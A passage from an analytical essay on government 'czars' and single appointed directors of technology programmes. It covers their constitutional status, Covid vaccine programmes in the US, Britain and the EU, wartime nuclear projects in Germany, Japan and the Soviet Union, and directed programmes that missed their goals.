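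Vaughn argued in the Brookings Institution's *Why an Ebola Czar Might Be Just What the Doctor Ordered* that czars are typically stronger when the president wanted the post than when Congress demanded it. He also thought they needed to know both the subject and how to run an organisation. Ron Klain, whom Obama appointed in 2014 to coordinate the Ebola response, said a successful czar needs access to the president, dedicated staff, money and full-time attention, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here’s Why It’s Actually OK To Call Kellyanne Conway The “Opioids Czar”*. A czar with all four would be fairly close to running a programme office.

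Even a successful czar can cause trouble elsewhere in government. In Government Executive's *Three Former Policy Czars Offer Advice for Ebola Point Man Ron Klain* (2014), the scholar Martha Kumar said that department heads naturally resent czars who move decisions into the White House. Senator Ernest Hollings described an early example in 1971, in remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service. He said he used to ask the agriculture secretary about food stamps and the commerce secretary about textiles, but now both he and the commerce secretary had to ask White House aides.

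### Are czars legal?

Part of the legal argument is about who counts as a czar. Law & Liberty's *All the President's Czars* reviews a book by Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, who reserve the word for officials with certain powers. They include executive officials who make final decisions on policies, budgets or rules without Senate confirmation, and confirmed officials to whom the president has given extra duties that no statute authorises. Their definition excludes advisers with no power to decide anything, even if newspapers call them czars.

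They think real czars violate the Constitution, because the Appointments Clause gives the Senate a role in choosing people with that kind of power. They trace the problem to the wartime directors. Woodrow Wilson relied on a 1918 law to give Bernard Baruch his authority over industry, but they read that law as letting the president create only one new agency, for aircraft production. They make a similar objection to the agencies Roosevelt created during the Second World War.

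Defenders reply that most so-called czars only advise and coordinate. The Congressional Research Service's survey includes the argument that they are like a member of Congress's personal staff, and that Senate confirmation would intrude on the president's right to choose his advisers. The Law & Liberty reviewer finds it odd to describe czars simply as a president taking power from Congress, because Congress has often gone along with them. Vaughn thinks the answer depends on what a particular czar does.

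The courts have not settled the hardest case, an official who exercises real power in a post that no law created. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, updated in May 2026, explains that the Supreme Court's definition of an officer requires a position "established by Law" as well as significant authority. Read literally, that definition might let a president avoid the clause by giving power to someone with no legal post. A federal appeals court suggested in 2012 that this would be "anomalous". Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that it would violate the Constitution, because presidents can fill offices but not create them. In May 2026 litigation was continuing over whether Elon Musk had exercised this kind of power in Trump's Department of Government Efficiency.

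The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* shows a safer way to appoint a director. The Court held that members of a panel of health experts, whose recommendations determined what insurers had to cover, did not need Senate confirmation because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations. A technology director could therefore serve without Senate confirmation under a department head who has the same control, if Congress has let the department head make the appointment. But the director would depend on that department's legal powers and have little authority over other departments.

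Giving a czar control of money complicates the legal position. The Justice Department's lawyers said in 2007 that making contracts for the government is a significant federal power, though the courts have not settled the point. A president who wants to avoid a confirmation fight therefore has a reason to give a czar an advisory role and leave the contracts with the departments. This may partly explain why so many czars have little control over spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Procedures to Confirm Nominees* cites a 2021 law that requires Senate confirmation for special envoys, coordinators and similar officials if they exercise significant authority.

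Critics also complain that unconfirmed czars do not answer to Congress. Tom Ridge, George W. Bush's first homeland security adviser, refused to testify formally before Congress in 2002, saying he was a presidential adviser. Later that year Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, whose head needed Senate confirmation, and Ridge became its first secretary.

But Senate confirmation affects Congress's legal power to compel testimony less than the critics suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service, committees have sought testimony from presidential advisers more than 70 times. They can issue a subpoena whether or not the Senate has confirmed the official. Confirmation helps in practice because nominees often promise under oath to cooperate with Congress, which means committees can later get what they want by asking.

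An adviser may still refuse to disclose advice to the president by claiming executive privilege. A 1997 appeals court decision limited this protection to the president, his White House advisers and their immediate staff, and to matters that the president decides himself. Some advisers also hold another job, like Jay Clayton, who runs a White House task force while serving as Director of National Intelligence. For them, the government has to show that the communication was part of advising the president. An official's work as head of an agency gets less protection.

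### One goal and one customer

Polaris and Apollo had other advantages besides control of money. Anyone could tell whether they had succeeded, and one organisation would use what they built. The coordinators in the second group had much vaguer aims and had to satisfy people who wanted different things.

| Programme | Goal | Main customer |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris | A missile that a submerged submarine can fire | The Navy |
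| Apollo | A man on the Moon and back by the end of 1969 | NASA |
| Nanotechnology initiative | Better research and more use of it | Some 25 agencies, and industry |
| Drug policy office | Less drug use and less harm from it | Police, doctors, border officials and others |
| Director of National Intelligence | Better intelligence and more cooperation | The president, diplomats and military commanders |

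Control of the money and a clear goal tend to go together. Congress is more willing to give one person billions of dollars when it knows what it will get and when. It's much harder to write a budget for "less harm from drugs", and police and doctors would disagree about how to spend it. So a comparison of these programmes cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the goal.

In 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to prepare for the year 2000, when many computers might have misread the date. He had a small staff and did not control the agencies' budgets, but he had a fixed deadline, and each agency could report how many of its important systems it had repaired. Government computers had few serious failures on 1 January 2000. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, so the risk may have been smaller than people feared, but the agencies had done the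 work Koskinen wanted.

NASA had its own budget and programme offices for the space shuttle, as it had for Apollo, but it needed the Air Force's support and designed the shuttle to suit both agencies. The Air Force wanted to launch large satellites and to be able to land after a single orbit, which required a bigger cargo bay and different wings. NASA also promised cheap, frequent flights for commercial customers. It had once talked of about 50 launches a year, but never managed more than nine, partly because the development budget was tight and partly because it tried to build one vehicle for customers with such different needs.

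## What did the Covid vaccine programmes show about appointed directors?

The goal for a Covid vaccine was clear in 2020. The vaccine had to protect most of the people who received it, be safe enough for healthy adults, and be available in hundreds of millions of doses, which governments would buy. The space shuttle had lacked both a clear goal and willing customers. The United States, Britain and the European Union each organised their vaccine programmes differently.

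### Two heads and two secretaries

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had two heads. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, led the science as chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply command, handled logistics as chief operating officer. They reported to a board co-chaired by the secretaries of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense (DOD), who had launched the programme in May 2020.

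Slaoui had little formal power. The contracts he recommended needed government officials' signatures. According to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), his job was to give technical advice and coordinate with other departments. He worked as a contractor for a dollar, which let him keep his GSK shares. Critics in Congress called the shares a conflict of interest because GSK was a partner in one of the vaccines.

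But the two departments had money, contracting staff and the power to issue priority ratings, and Slaoui and Perna could use all of these as long as the secretaries supported them. Officials told GAO that having senior leaders in routine working meetings cut months off the usual time for a contract. At first, though, two vaccine companies had to give the same information to several groups of officials and were unsure who was making the decisions.

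### Paying for vaccines before they worked

Slaoui's team considered four vaccine technologies and backed two candidates in each of three: mRNA, viral-vector and protein vaccines. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making a protein found on the surface of the virus. A viral-vector vaccine carries those instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that a candidate had to be able to start its final trials between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

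| Company | Technology | Initial US production award, for 100 million doses | Emergency authorisation in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | August 2020, $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020, $1.2 billion | Never |
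| Novavax | Protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | Never |

This was the strategy of parallel paths, designed so that one failure would not end the programme. If mRNA vaccines had proved unsafe, four other candidates would have remained. If one company had manufacturing trouble, another using the same technology might still have succeeded.

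The companies also ran their trials faster than usual. One reviewed its results in three weeks before moving to the final phase, a review that might normally have taken six months. The companies began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Suppose a company needs four months and $600 million to make its first 40 million doses, and the vaccine has an even chance of passing its trials. Starting early wastes $300 million on average, but if the vaccine works, the doses are ready four months sooner. Few companies would take that gamble alone, but for a government whose economy had partly shut down, the expected loss was small compared with the benefit of having a vaccine sooner.

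The contracts divided the risk differently for each company, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. In August the government ordered 100 million doses from Moderna at $12.25 each, to be paid for in stages, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the vaccine was authorised by the end of January. Pfizer took no federal money for development and would receive $19.50 a dose only after authorisation and delivery. Officials stationed people in other companies' factories, but Pfizer's contract gave them no right to do so.

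Some manufacturing supplies that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. By December 2020 the departments had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, and most of the companies said the ratings helped. Janssen warned that giving ratings to several vaccine makers could cause shortages of other medicines and encourage hoarding. Officials also saw signs that the ratings were making it harder for flu vaccine producers to get supplies, though HHS thought worldwide demand was the main cause of the supply shortages. This was a smaller version of the problem with priority ratings in 1942.

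DOD also lent quality-control staff to Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor in Baltimore that was making both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines. Workers there still contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's and ruined about 15 million doses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted production at the plant in April 2021.

Operation Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It met the deadline for the first doses. The FDA authorised two vaccines, each about 95% effective, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Producing all 300 million doses took longer. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January and 226 million by 29 March. They were then releasing about 24 million a week, fast enough to reach 300 million in late April. The government had committed about $13 billion by the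 end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March.

### Who decided whether the vaccines were safe

Slaoui could recommend a vaccine and help its maker produce it, but he had no authority to decide whether it worked. In the large trials, neither the volunteers nor the people running the trial knew who had received the vaccine and who a placebo. Independent monitoring boards of experts could see the results for each group and recommend stopping a trial. The FDA then decided whether Americans could use the vaccine. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, had helped to plan Operation Warp Speed and suggested its name. He left the programme within weeks because he would have to judge its products.

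In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its trials after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. British regulators let the British trial resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October. The US government ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, but the company never obtained American authorisation for its vaccine.

The FDA can authorise a vaccine in an emergency if it is reasonable to believe that the vaccine may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Officials wanted a stricter test for something that millions of healthy people would receive. They drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half the volunteers in the final trial for two months after their last dose, since most vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks.

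The two most advanced trials had started in late July, and the volunteers needed two doses, so the two-month rule made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. Trump called the guidance political and said he might not approve it, and the White House held it up for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA included the rule in papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, so the companies would see it anyway. The White House cleared the guidance the same day.

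Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, when it had enough follow-up, so the FDA's rule delayed its application by 11 days at most. Some economists objected to any delay while more than a thousand Americans a day were dying. Many people were already worried that politicians would rush a vaccine, and in September nine vaccine makers had publicly promised to wait for evidence from large trials before they applied. I think the FDA made the right choice, because few doses were ready and dropping the rule could have led more people to refuse the vaccine.

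The FDA was only partly separate from the programme, however. It belongs to HHS, whose secretary, Alex Azar, co-chaired Operation Warp Speed's board. On 11 December newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or look for another job. Hahn disputed the account. The agency's place in the government gave it little protection from political pressure, and it relied more on advisers who met in public and on career scientists such as Marks, who had said he would resign if the agency approved an unproven vaccine.

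### From the warehouse to the clinic

Administration officials had promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* gives the official figures for the first few weeks, and GAO gives those for March.

| Date | Doses distributed | Doses given | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | 12.4 million | 2.8 million | 23% |
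| 14 January 2021 | 30.6 million | 11.1 million | 36% |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82% |

Clinics could take three days to report a dose, and states another day to check it, so the early figures are somewhat too low, but these delays explain only part of the gap. In late December officials changed their promise from vaccinating 20 million people to making doses available, according to CBS News' *The COVID vaccine rollout is falling millions of doses short. Here's why*. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Perna blamed the weather, the holidays and poor planning by the states.

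State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses were coming or when. Federal planners had worked mainly with the states, leaving out some of the local health departments and clinics that would give the injections. Deliveries in the second week were smaller than states expected. Perna apologised, explaining that his forecasts to governors had included doses not yet ready to ship. On 12 January, before any extra doses had arrived, Azar told states to start vaccinating everyone over 65.

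States were also short of money. State health officials had asked for $8.4 billion, but by the day vaccinations began, HHS had announced only $200 million to help states prepare. It added $140 million the next day. At the end of December, Congress provided nearly $9 billion for distribution, too late for states to hire and train people for the first weeks.

Perna could send an officer to most of the factories, but he had no similar control over the 64 state, territorial and city vaccination programmes, or the hospitals and pharmacies they used. In September 2020, GAO had recommended that HHS set a date for a national distribution plan and explain how it would coordinate everyone involved. Some states did well anyway. West Virginia, which used local pharmacies instead of relying on the national chains in the federal plan, was among the fastest in the country for several weeks.

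### Kate Bingham's taskforce

In May 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, appointed Kate Bingham as sole head of the Vaccine Taskforce. She was a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies. She was unpaid, reported directly to Johnson and served until the end of the year. Critics objected that he had not held an open competition for the post and that she was married to a Treasury minister.

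The taskforce was part of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and ministers had to approve its spending. According to BEIS's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020 Achievements and Future Strategy* (2020), Johnson gave the taskforce the objectives of securing vaccines for Britain as quickly as possible, helping distribute them abroad, and preparing the country for future pandemics.

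Like Slaoui, Bingham bought several types of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. The National Audit Office, which audits spending for Parliament, examined the contracts in its *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). By December the contracts covered 267 million doses, about four for every person in Britain, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, or about £11 a dose. They included 100 million doses from AstraZeneca, signed for in August, 60 million from the French company Valneva, signed for in September, and 40 million from Pfizer. The country did not need all of these doses, and the government cancelled the Valneva order in September 2021.

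Bingham did not approve or deliver vaccines. The medicines regulator approved Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA authorised it. In England the National Health Service (NHS) ran the vaccination campaign. Family doctors already had lists of their patients' ages and illnesses, so it was fairly easy to invite the most vulnerable first. By mid-February about 15 million people in Britain had received a first dose. The government had also decided to leave up to 12 weeks between doses, which let it give more people a first dose.

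By the end of October 2021, 85% of adults in England had received two doses, according to the National Audit Office's *The roll-out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) put the share at 86% among white British adults but 48% among those of Chinese origin. It also reported funding of £4.6 billion for the taskforce and £3.7 billion for deployment up to March 2022. Britain therefore budgeted about 80p for delivery for every pound it gave the taskforce, while American states began with very little money for delivery.

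Britain and the United States both handed the vaccines over to others for delivery, but Britain's NHS was a single national organisation with money and a list of patients. This suggests that the American difficulties came less from the handover than from poor preparation by both those handing over the vaccines and those taking over delivery.

The taskforce made less progress on preparing for future pandemics, which shows that a temporary director can do an urgent job well without leaving much in place afterwards. In 2022 the government sold an unfinished vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire, and Bingham told MPs that it had let much of the taskforce's work lapse.

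### One contract for 27 countries

The EU spread responsibility more widely. In June 2020 its member states agreed that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would negotiate for all of them. A steering board with a representative from every country oversaw the work, and officials from seven countries joined the negotiations. The Commission made advance payments from a shared fund of more than €2 billion, while the countries paid for their own doses and ran their own vaccination campaigns.

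| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement with Pfizer | July 2020 | July 2020 | November 2020 |
| First vaccine authorised | 11 December | 2 December | 21 December |
| Vaccinations began | 14 December | 8 December | 27 December |
| Doses given per 100 people by 31 January 2021 | About 9 | About 14 | About 3 |

Slow buying was only one reason for the EU's late start. Its regulator took almost three weeks longer than Britain's to approve Pfizer's vaccine, and some countries were slow to use the doses they had. Signing a contract early did not guarantee early delivery either. The EU and Britain both signed contracts with AstraZeneca at the end of August, but the company delivered only about 30 million doses to the EU in the first three months of 2021, far fewer than the Commission had expected. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Britain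 had reached its original agreement three months earlier, giving the company more time to fix problems in its British supply chain. He had a reason to defend his company, but his account is consistent with Britain having started to fund the Oxford vaccine in the spring.

The Commission also bargained harder over prices and over who would pay if a vaccine harmed people. Saving €4 on each of the 200 million doses in its first Pfizer contract would have saved €800 million, about half an hour of the EU's economic output, and even a short delay could easily have cost more.

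Still, joint purchasing gave small countries the same access as Germany and France and stopped member states from bidding against one another. A director told only to be quick might have given up both benefits. The EU also overtook the United States in doses per head in the summer of 2021, and by the end of August 70% of its adults were fully vaccinated.

### Would it work for something else?

Slaoui and Bingham started with technologies that other people had spent decades developing. All six companies in the American programme told GAO that earlier work on their technologies had helped them move faster. Janssen had already used its viral vector in an Ebola vaccine, and the Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013. Scientists had also studied two related coronaviruses and learned how to stabilise the surface protein that most of the vaccines used.

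The trials also provided a clear test. In June 2020 the FDA said that a Covid vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. Officials could therefore promise to buy a vaccine before it existed and know later whether they had received what they ordered. Such a contract is much harder to write when buyers disagree about what a good product would do, or when nobody can measure its effects for years.

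In May 2020 Johnson appointed another director, Dido Harding, to run England's Test and Trace programme, which looked for infected people and asked their contacts to stay at home. She also reported to him, and her programme's budget was £37 billion over two years, several times what the taskforce received. In March 2021 a committee of MPs found no clear evidence of how much the programme had reduced infections. Harding's job was harder to define than the taskforce's, and even with a large budget and a direct line to the prime minister, she depended on millions of people agreeing to isolate, often without pay.

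Even a well-defined product and a government ready to buy it may not be enough for a programme to succeed. In 1997 President Clinton set a ten-year target for developing an HIV vaccine, comparing the search to the Moon landing, and announced a new vaccine research centre at the National Institutes of Health. Nobody has yet produced an effective HIV vaccine, because the virus mutates quickly and hides in immune cells. But the centre kept working on vaccines for other viruses, and in January 2020 its scientists helped design Moderna's Covid vaccine.

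## Did the single directors cause the successes?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed all had directors and succeeded, but the directors may not have been the reason. Governments tend to appoint a director when a goal is urgent, experts think they can reach it and money is plentiful. Programmes that start under those conditions are more likely to succeed than most, whoever runs them.

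An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a government runs 100 technology programmes, half of them urgent and well funded. Of those, 60% succeed, compared with 20% of the rest, with or without a director. The government appoints directors to 40 of the urgent programmes and 10 of the others.

| | Successes with a director | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and well funded | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
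| Other programmes | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All programmes | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Programmes with directors seem almost twice as likely to succeed, even though the directors made no difference to the outcome. Fame makes the comparison more misleading. If people remember all 26 directed successes but only 5 of the 24 directed failures, directed programmes will seem to succeed 84% of the time.

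Programmes that changed their leadership partway through are better evidence, because the goal stayed the same. Groves replaced Marshall on the bomb project, and Mueller took control of NASA's centres. But governments usually change leaders when a programme is going badly, and it might have improved anyway. Other countries that wanted the same weapon are also useful comparisons, as are programmes that had a single director but missed their goals.

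### Rival projects in Germany and Japan

In April 1939, four months after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, two groups of German scientists wrote to different parts of the government about its possible uses. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a comparison of early reactors in six countries, one letter reached Abraham Esau, head of the physics section of the Reich Research Council, and the other reached the Army. When war began in September, the Army ordered Esau's side to stop its uranium research and took the uranium oxide he had collected.

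The Army also took over a physics institute in Berlin and put one of its own experts, Kurt Diebner, in charge. The staff had wanted Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, who continued his own reactor experiments in Leipzig. Diebner's group had another laboratory outside Berlin, and it competed with Heisenberg's group for uranium and heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. The Post Office paid for separate nuclear research.

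This rivalry harmed the German project. The last German reactor experiment, in a cellar at Haigerloch in 1945, used 664 cubes of uranium and could not sustain a chain reaction. Diebner's group had about 400 more cubes. Combining the two stocks would have brought the reactor closer to working, though the reactor would probably also have needed more heavy water. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, plans for a heavy-water plant in Germany dragged on for a year amid disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents.

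Poor coordination does not explain why Germany decided not to build an atomic bomb. American investigators who followed the Allied armies into Germany concluded that the German programme had lacked overall direction, but the American work was no better organised in 1940. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history of the German project, points out that the two programmes went in opposite directions between the autumn of 1941 and the middle of 1942.

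On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, who oversaw the German Army's uranium research, told the institutes that the work was justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. Eleven days later the Army decided to cut its funding and return the project to the Research Council. In March 1942, by contrast, Roosevelt told Bush to press ahead because time was essential.

Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in early June 1942 and told him that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large reactor. The biographical paper *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* argues that this meeting only confirmed the earlier decision to give nuclear research a low profile.

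Germany's nuclear project also had a much smaller budget, about 8 million reichsmarks (roughly $2 million), or about a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) argues that Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but would take far too much industrial work to finish during the war, and that the government gave up on building one for this reason.

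The German scientists may have been too pessimistic. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who thought they overestimated the difficulties because they never carefully estimated how much material a fast chain reaction needed. After Hiroshima, Heisenberg argued that a bomb would take about a ton of enriched uranium. In 1941 a British committee had put the figure at about 11 kilograms. Another German physicist, Walther Bothe, had wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor, which left the programme dependent on scarce heavy water. One director over all the groups might have demanded a second measurement, but a director who trusted Heisenberg and Bothe would have made the same decisions faster.

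Germany did appoint directors later. In 1942 Esau became "plenipotentiary" for nuclear physics under Hermann Göring, but he had little political influence. The head of the foundation that funded the Berlin institute soon told Esau that he, not Esau, would divide the research between the two reactor groups. Walther Gerlach, who replaced Esau in January 1944, had insisted on absolute authority over the money, but he let the groups carry on separately until almost the end of the war. Bombing was already forcing the laboratories to move when he took over, so his appointment is a poor test of what a strong director could have done in 1940.

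The project's low priority probably caused much of its fragmentation. Even at its largest, it had only about 70 scientists, and nobody was likely to appoint a director like Groves to run a project that small.

Japan's nuclear work was also divided. The Army paid Yoshio Nishina's group in Tokyo to separate uranium by thermal diffusion, while the Navy paid Bunsaku Arakatsu's group in Kyoto to work on centrifuges. In 1943 physicists advising the Navy concluded that a bomb was possible but that even the United States would probably not make one during the war. An American air raid destroyed Nishina's equipment in April 1945, before it had produced any useful enriched uranium.

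Merging the projects would not have given Japan the uranium it lacked. In May 1945 a German submarine bound for Japan surrendered to the Americans carrying 560 kilograms of uranium oxide. The oxide's purpose is still unclear, but it contained only about 3.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a tenth of the amount in the Hiroshima bomb.

### Beria's committee

The Soviet bomb project began in 1943 with a small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Beria could spend almost without limit, take factories and materials from other ministries, and use tens of thousands of prisoners as builders. He also ran the gathering of foreign intelligence for the project. This was more power than Groves had. The project tested its first bomb in August 1949,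 when American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

But Beria also had a design that already worked, which Groves had lacked. Reed writes that even the first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946, was based on an American design that spies had obtained. The 1949 bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb, using information from Klaus Fuchs and others. Kurchatov's scientists had a lighter and more powerful design, but they tested the copy first because it was less likely to fail. Historians often estimate that espionage saved a year or two. Hiroshima had also shown that a large enough effort would produce a bomb, and doubt about this had stopped Germany.

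Beria's committee took 48 months from its creation to its first test, while Groves took 34 from his appointment. The Soviet Union had just survived an invasion and had little uranium at first, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two men, but it gives no reason to think that harsher command was faster.

The Soviet bomb project certainly did more harm in other ways. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa soon left the committee, and the next year he lost his institute. Workers at the plutonium plant in the Urals received dangerous doses of radiation, and the plant's managers released waste into a river that villagers relied on for water.

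The same government later lost the race to the Moon. It did not commit itself to a landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy, and it divided the work among rival design bureaus. All four launches of its giant N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. Rivalry between the designers hurt the programme, but so did a shortage of money. For example, engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground before launching it. As in wartime Germany, the divided programme also had fewer resources than its rival.

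### Directed programmes that missed their goals

Oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian Revolution, and in 1980 Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and oil shale. The corporation's chairman and board could guarantee the companies' loans and the prices of their fuel. Their target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress authorised $20 billion at first and expected to add as much as $68 billion later.

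The few plants the corporation supported could have produced at most a few per cent of the 1987 target. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, attributes the corporation's end in 1986 to lower energy prices, environmental problems, lack of support from the Reagan administration and administrative difficulties.

Falling oil prices did the most damage. Imported oil cost American refiners about $37 a barrel in 1981 but only $14 in 1986. If synthetic oil had cost $60 a barrel and the government had paid the difference, the subsidy for 500,000 barrels a day would have doubled from $4.2 billion a year to $8.4 billion. The corporation was also badly run, and for much of 1984 it had too few board members to make decisions, but good managers could not have prevented the fall in oil prices. A coal-gas plant in North Dakota, which the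 Energy Department had backed separately, worked well technically, yet its owners defaulted on their federal loan in 1985. The goal was also partly at fault, because Congress had set a production target before anyone knew what the fuel would cost.

In 1971 President Nixon called for a campaign against cancer like the efforts that had split the atom and reached the Moon. Mowery, Nelson and Martin note in *Technology policy and global warming* that some supporters wanted a National Cancer Authority, independent of the National Institutes of Health, that would report directly to the White House. Congress instead kept the National Cancer Institute within the National Institutes of Health but let its director send a budget request straight to the president. The institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. Congress also pressed the institute's managers to replace some open-ended research grants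 with contracts, which set deadlines and specify results.

One large contract programme searched for viruses that cause cancer in people. Viruses turned out not to cause most common cancers. Outside reviewers also complained in 1974 that a small group of insiders was sharing out the contracts. But the programme paid for tools that later helped scientists study cancer genes and HIV.

The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose by about 8% between 1971 and 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades. Much of the fall came from people smoking less, and some from earlier diagnosis and better treatment. The original goal was more at fault than the organisation. Cancer is many diseases, scientists in 1971 did not know what made a cell cancerous, and it is much harder to set a contract deadline for a discovery than for delivering a machine.

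Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry started in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, ran a central laboratory with researchers borrowed from the large electronics companies. The government spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, over ten years. Fuchi chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The laboratory designed special machines to carry out many of these deductions at once.

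By 1992 the machines worked and were fast, but few companies wanted them. Ordinary computers with cheap, mass-produced chips had improved so quickly that the special hardware offered little advantage. Logic programming had not produced computers that could hold a conversation either. The technical goal and the market both contributed to the failure, and the organisation made it worse by keeping the project on one path for ten years. Between 1976 and 1980 the same ministry had run a joint project on making memory chips, which helped Japanese companies catch up with American ones. The Japanese companies in that project knew what they wanted to make and already had customers for it.

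### How many problems are like the bomb?

Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) responded to calls for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo programme to deal with climate change. Richard Nelson had written the RAND study of parallel paths half a century earlier. All three thought the government should fund clean technology, but that the two projects were the wrong model.

Mowery and colleagues' main argument is that clean energy technologies have different customers from the bomb and the Moon rocket. The government developed those two for its own use, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to buy them. Power companies, farmers and drivers around the world would have to adopt clean energy technologies, often in place of equipment that was cheaper and more reliable at first. Manufacturers would keep improving the technologies for decades by learning from users. A director can order a prototype but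 cannot make millions of people replace their cars, so they thought that a carbon price and other ways of increasing demand mattered as much as research.

They also pointed to technologies that had done well without a director. After 1945, several American military and civilian agencies paid for research on computers and semiconductors, and none was responsible for overall strategy. This let researchers try many approaches while nobody knew which was best. The armed services bought the early products at high prices and often required a supplier to share its know-how with a second manufacturer.

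In Britain, an official report in 1971 proposed that the health department should decide what medical research it needed and commission it, as a customer would. The department received a large part of the Medical Research Council's funds, but the money and authority were of little use because it did not know enough about the science to propose its own projects. The government ended the arrangement for medical research in 1981.

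Mowery and colleagues favoured a central body to set broad priorities, follow progress and evaluate the results, rather than leaving everything to separate agencies.

Their evidence also has a selection problem, because computing and medical research are famous successes of distributed funding. They do include British farm research, which had fewer funding sources and a weaker record, but it also had weaker links with universities and industry. In *Technology Policy and Global Warming*, a comment on their article, Hargadon (2010) treats the choice of historical examples as an important question in itself, because it affects how much governments invest and in which technologies.

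Stine, writing for the Congressional Research Service, compared spending on both projects with federal spending on energy technology research, all in 2008 dollars.

| Programme | Total | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of the economy in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
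| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the late 1970s, energy research received as much money per year as Apollo had on average, and more than the Manhattan Project. The economy had grown, so this was a smaller commitment for the country, but lack of money cannot fully explain the weaker results. In 1977 Congress also combined the federal energy research agency and about 50 other offices and programmes into a new Department of Energy.

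Stine found clearer differences in the goals and the customers. Energy research was supposed to diversify the country's energy sources, protect the environment and produce something companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Shale oil, for example, might reduce imports but cause more pollution. The energy crisis was mainly an economic threat, though President Carter called it the "moral equivalent of war", and support for the research declined when oil became cheap again.

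### When time is short

Supporters of single directors can accept most of this, because they only have to show that urgent programmes need somebody who can make decisions quickly. Reed takes a similar lesson from the German and American bomb projects, arguing that complex technical projects need effective organisation and management as well as capable scientists.

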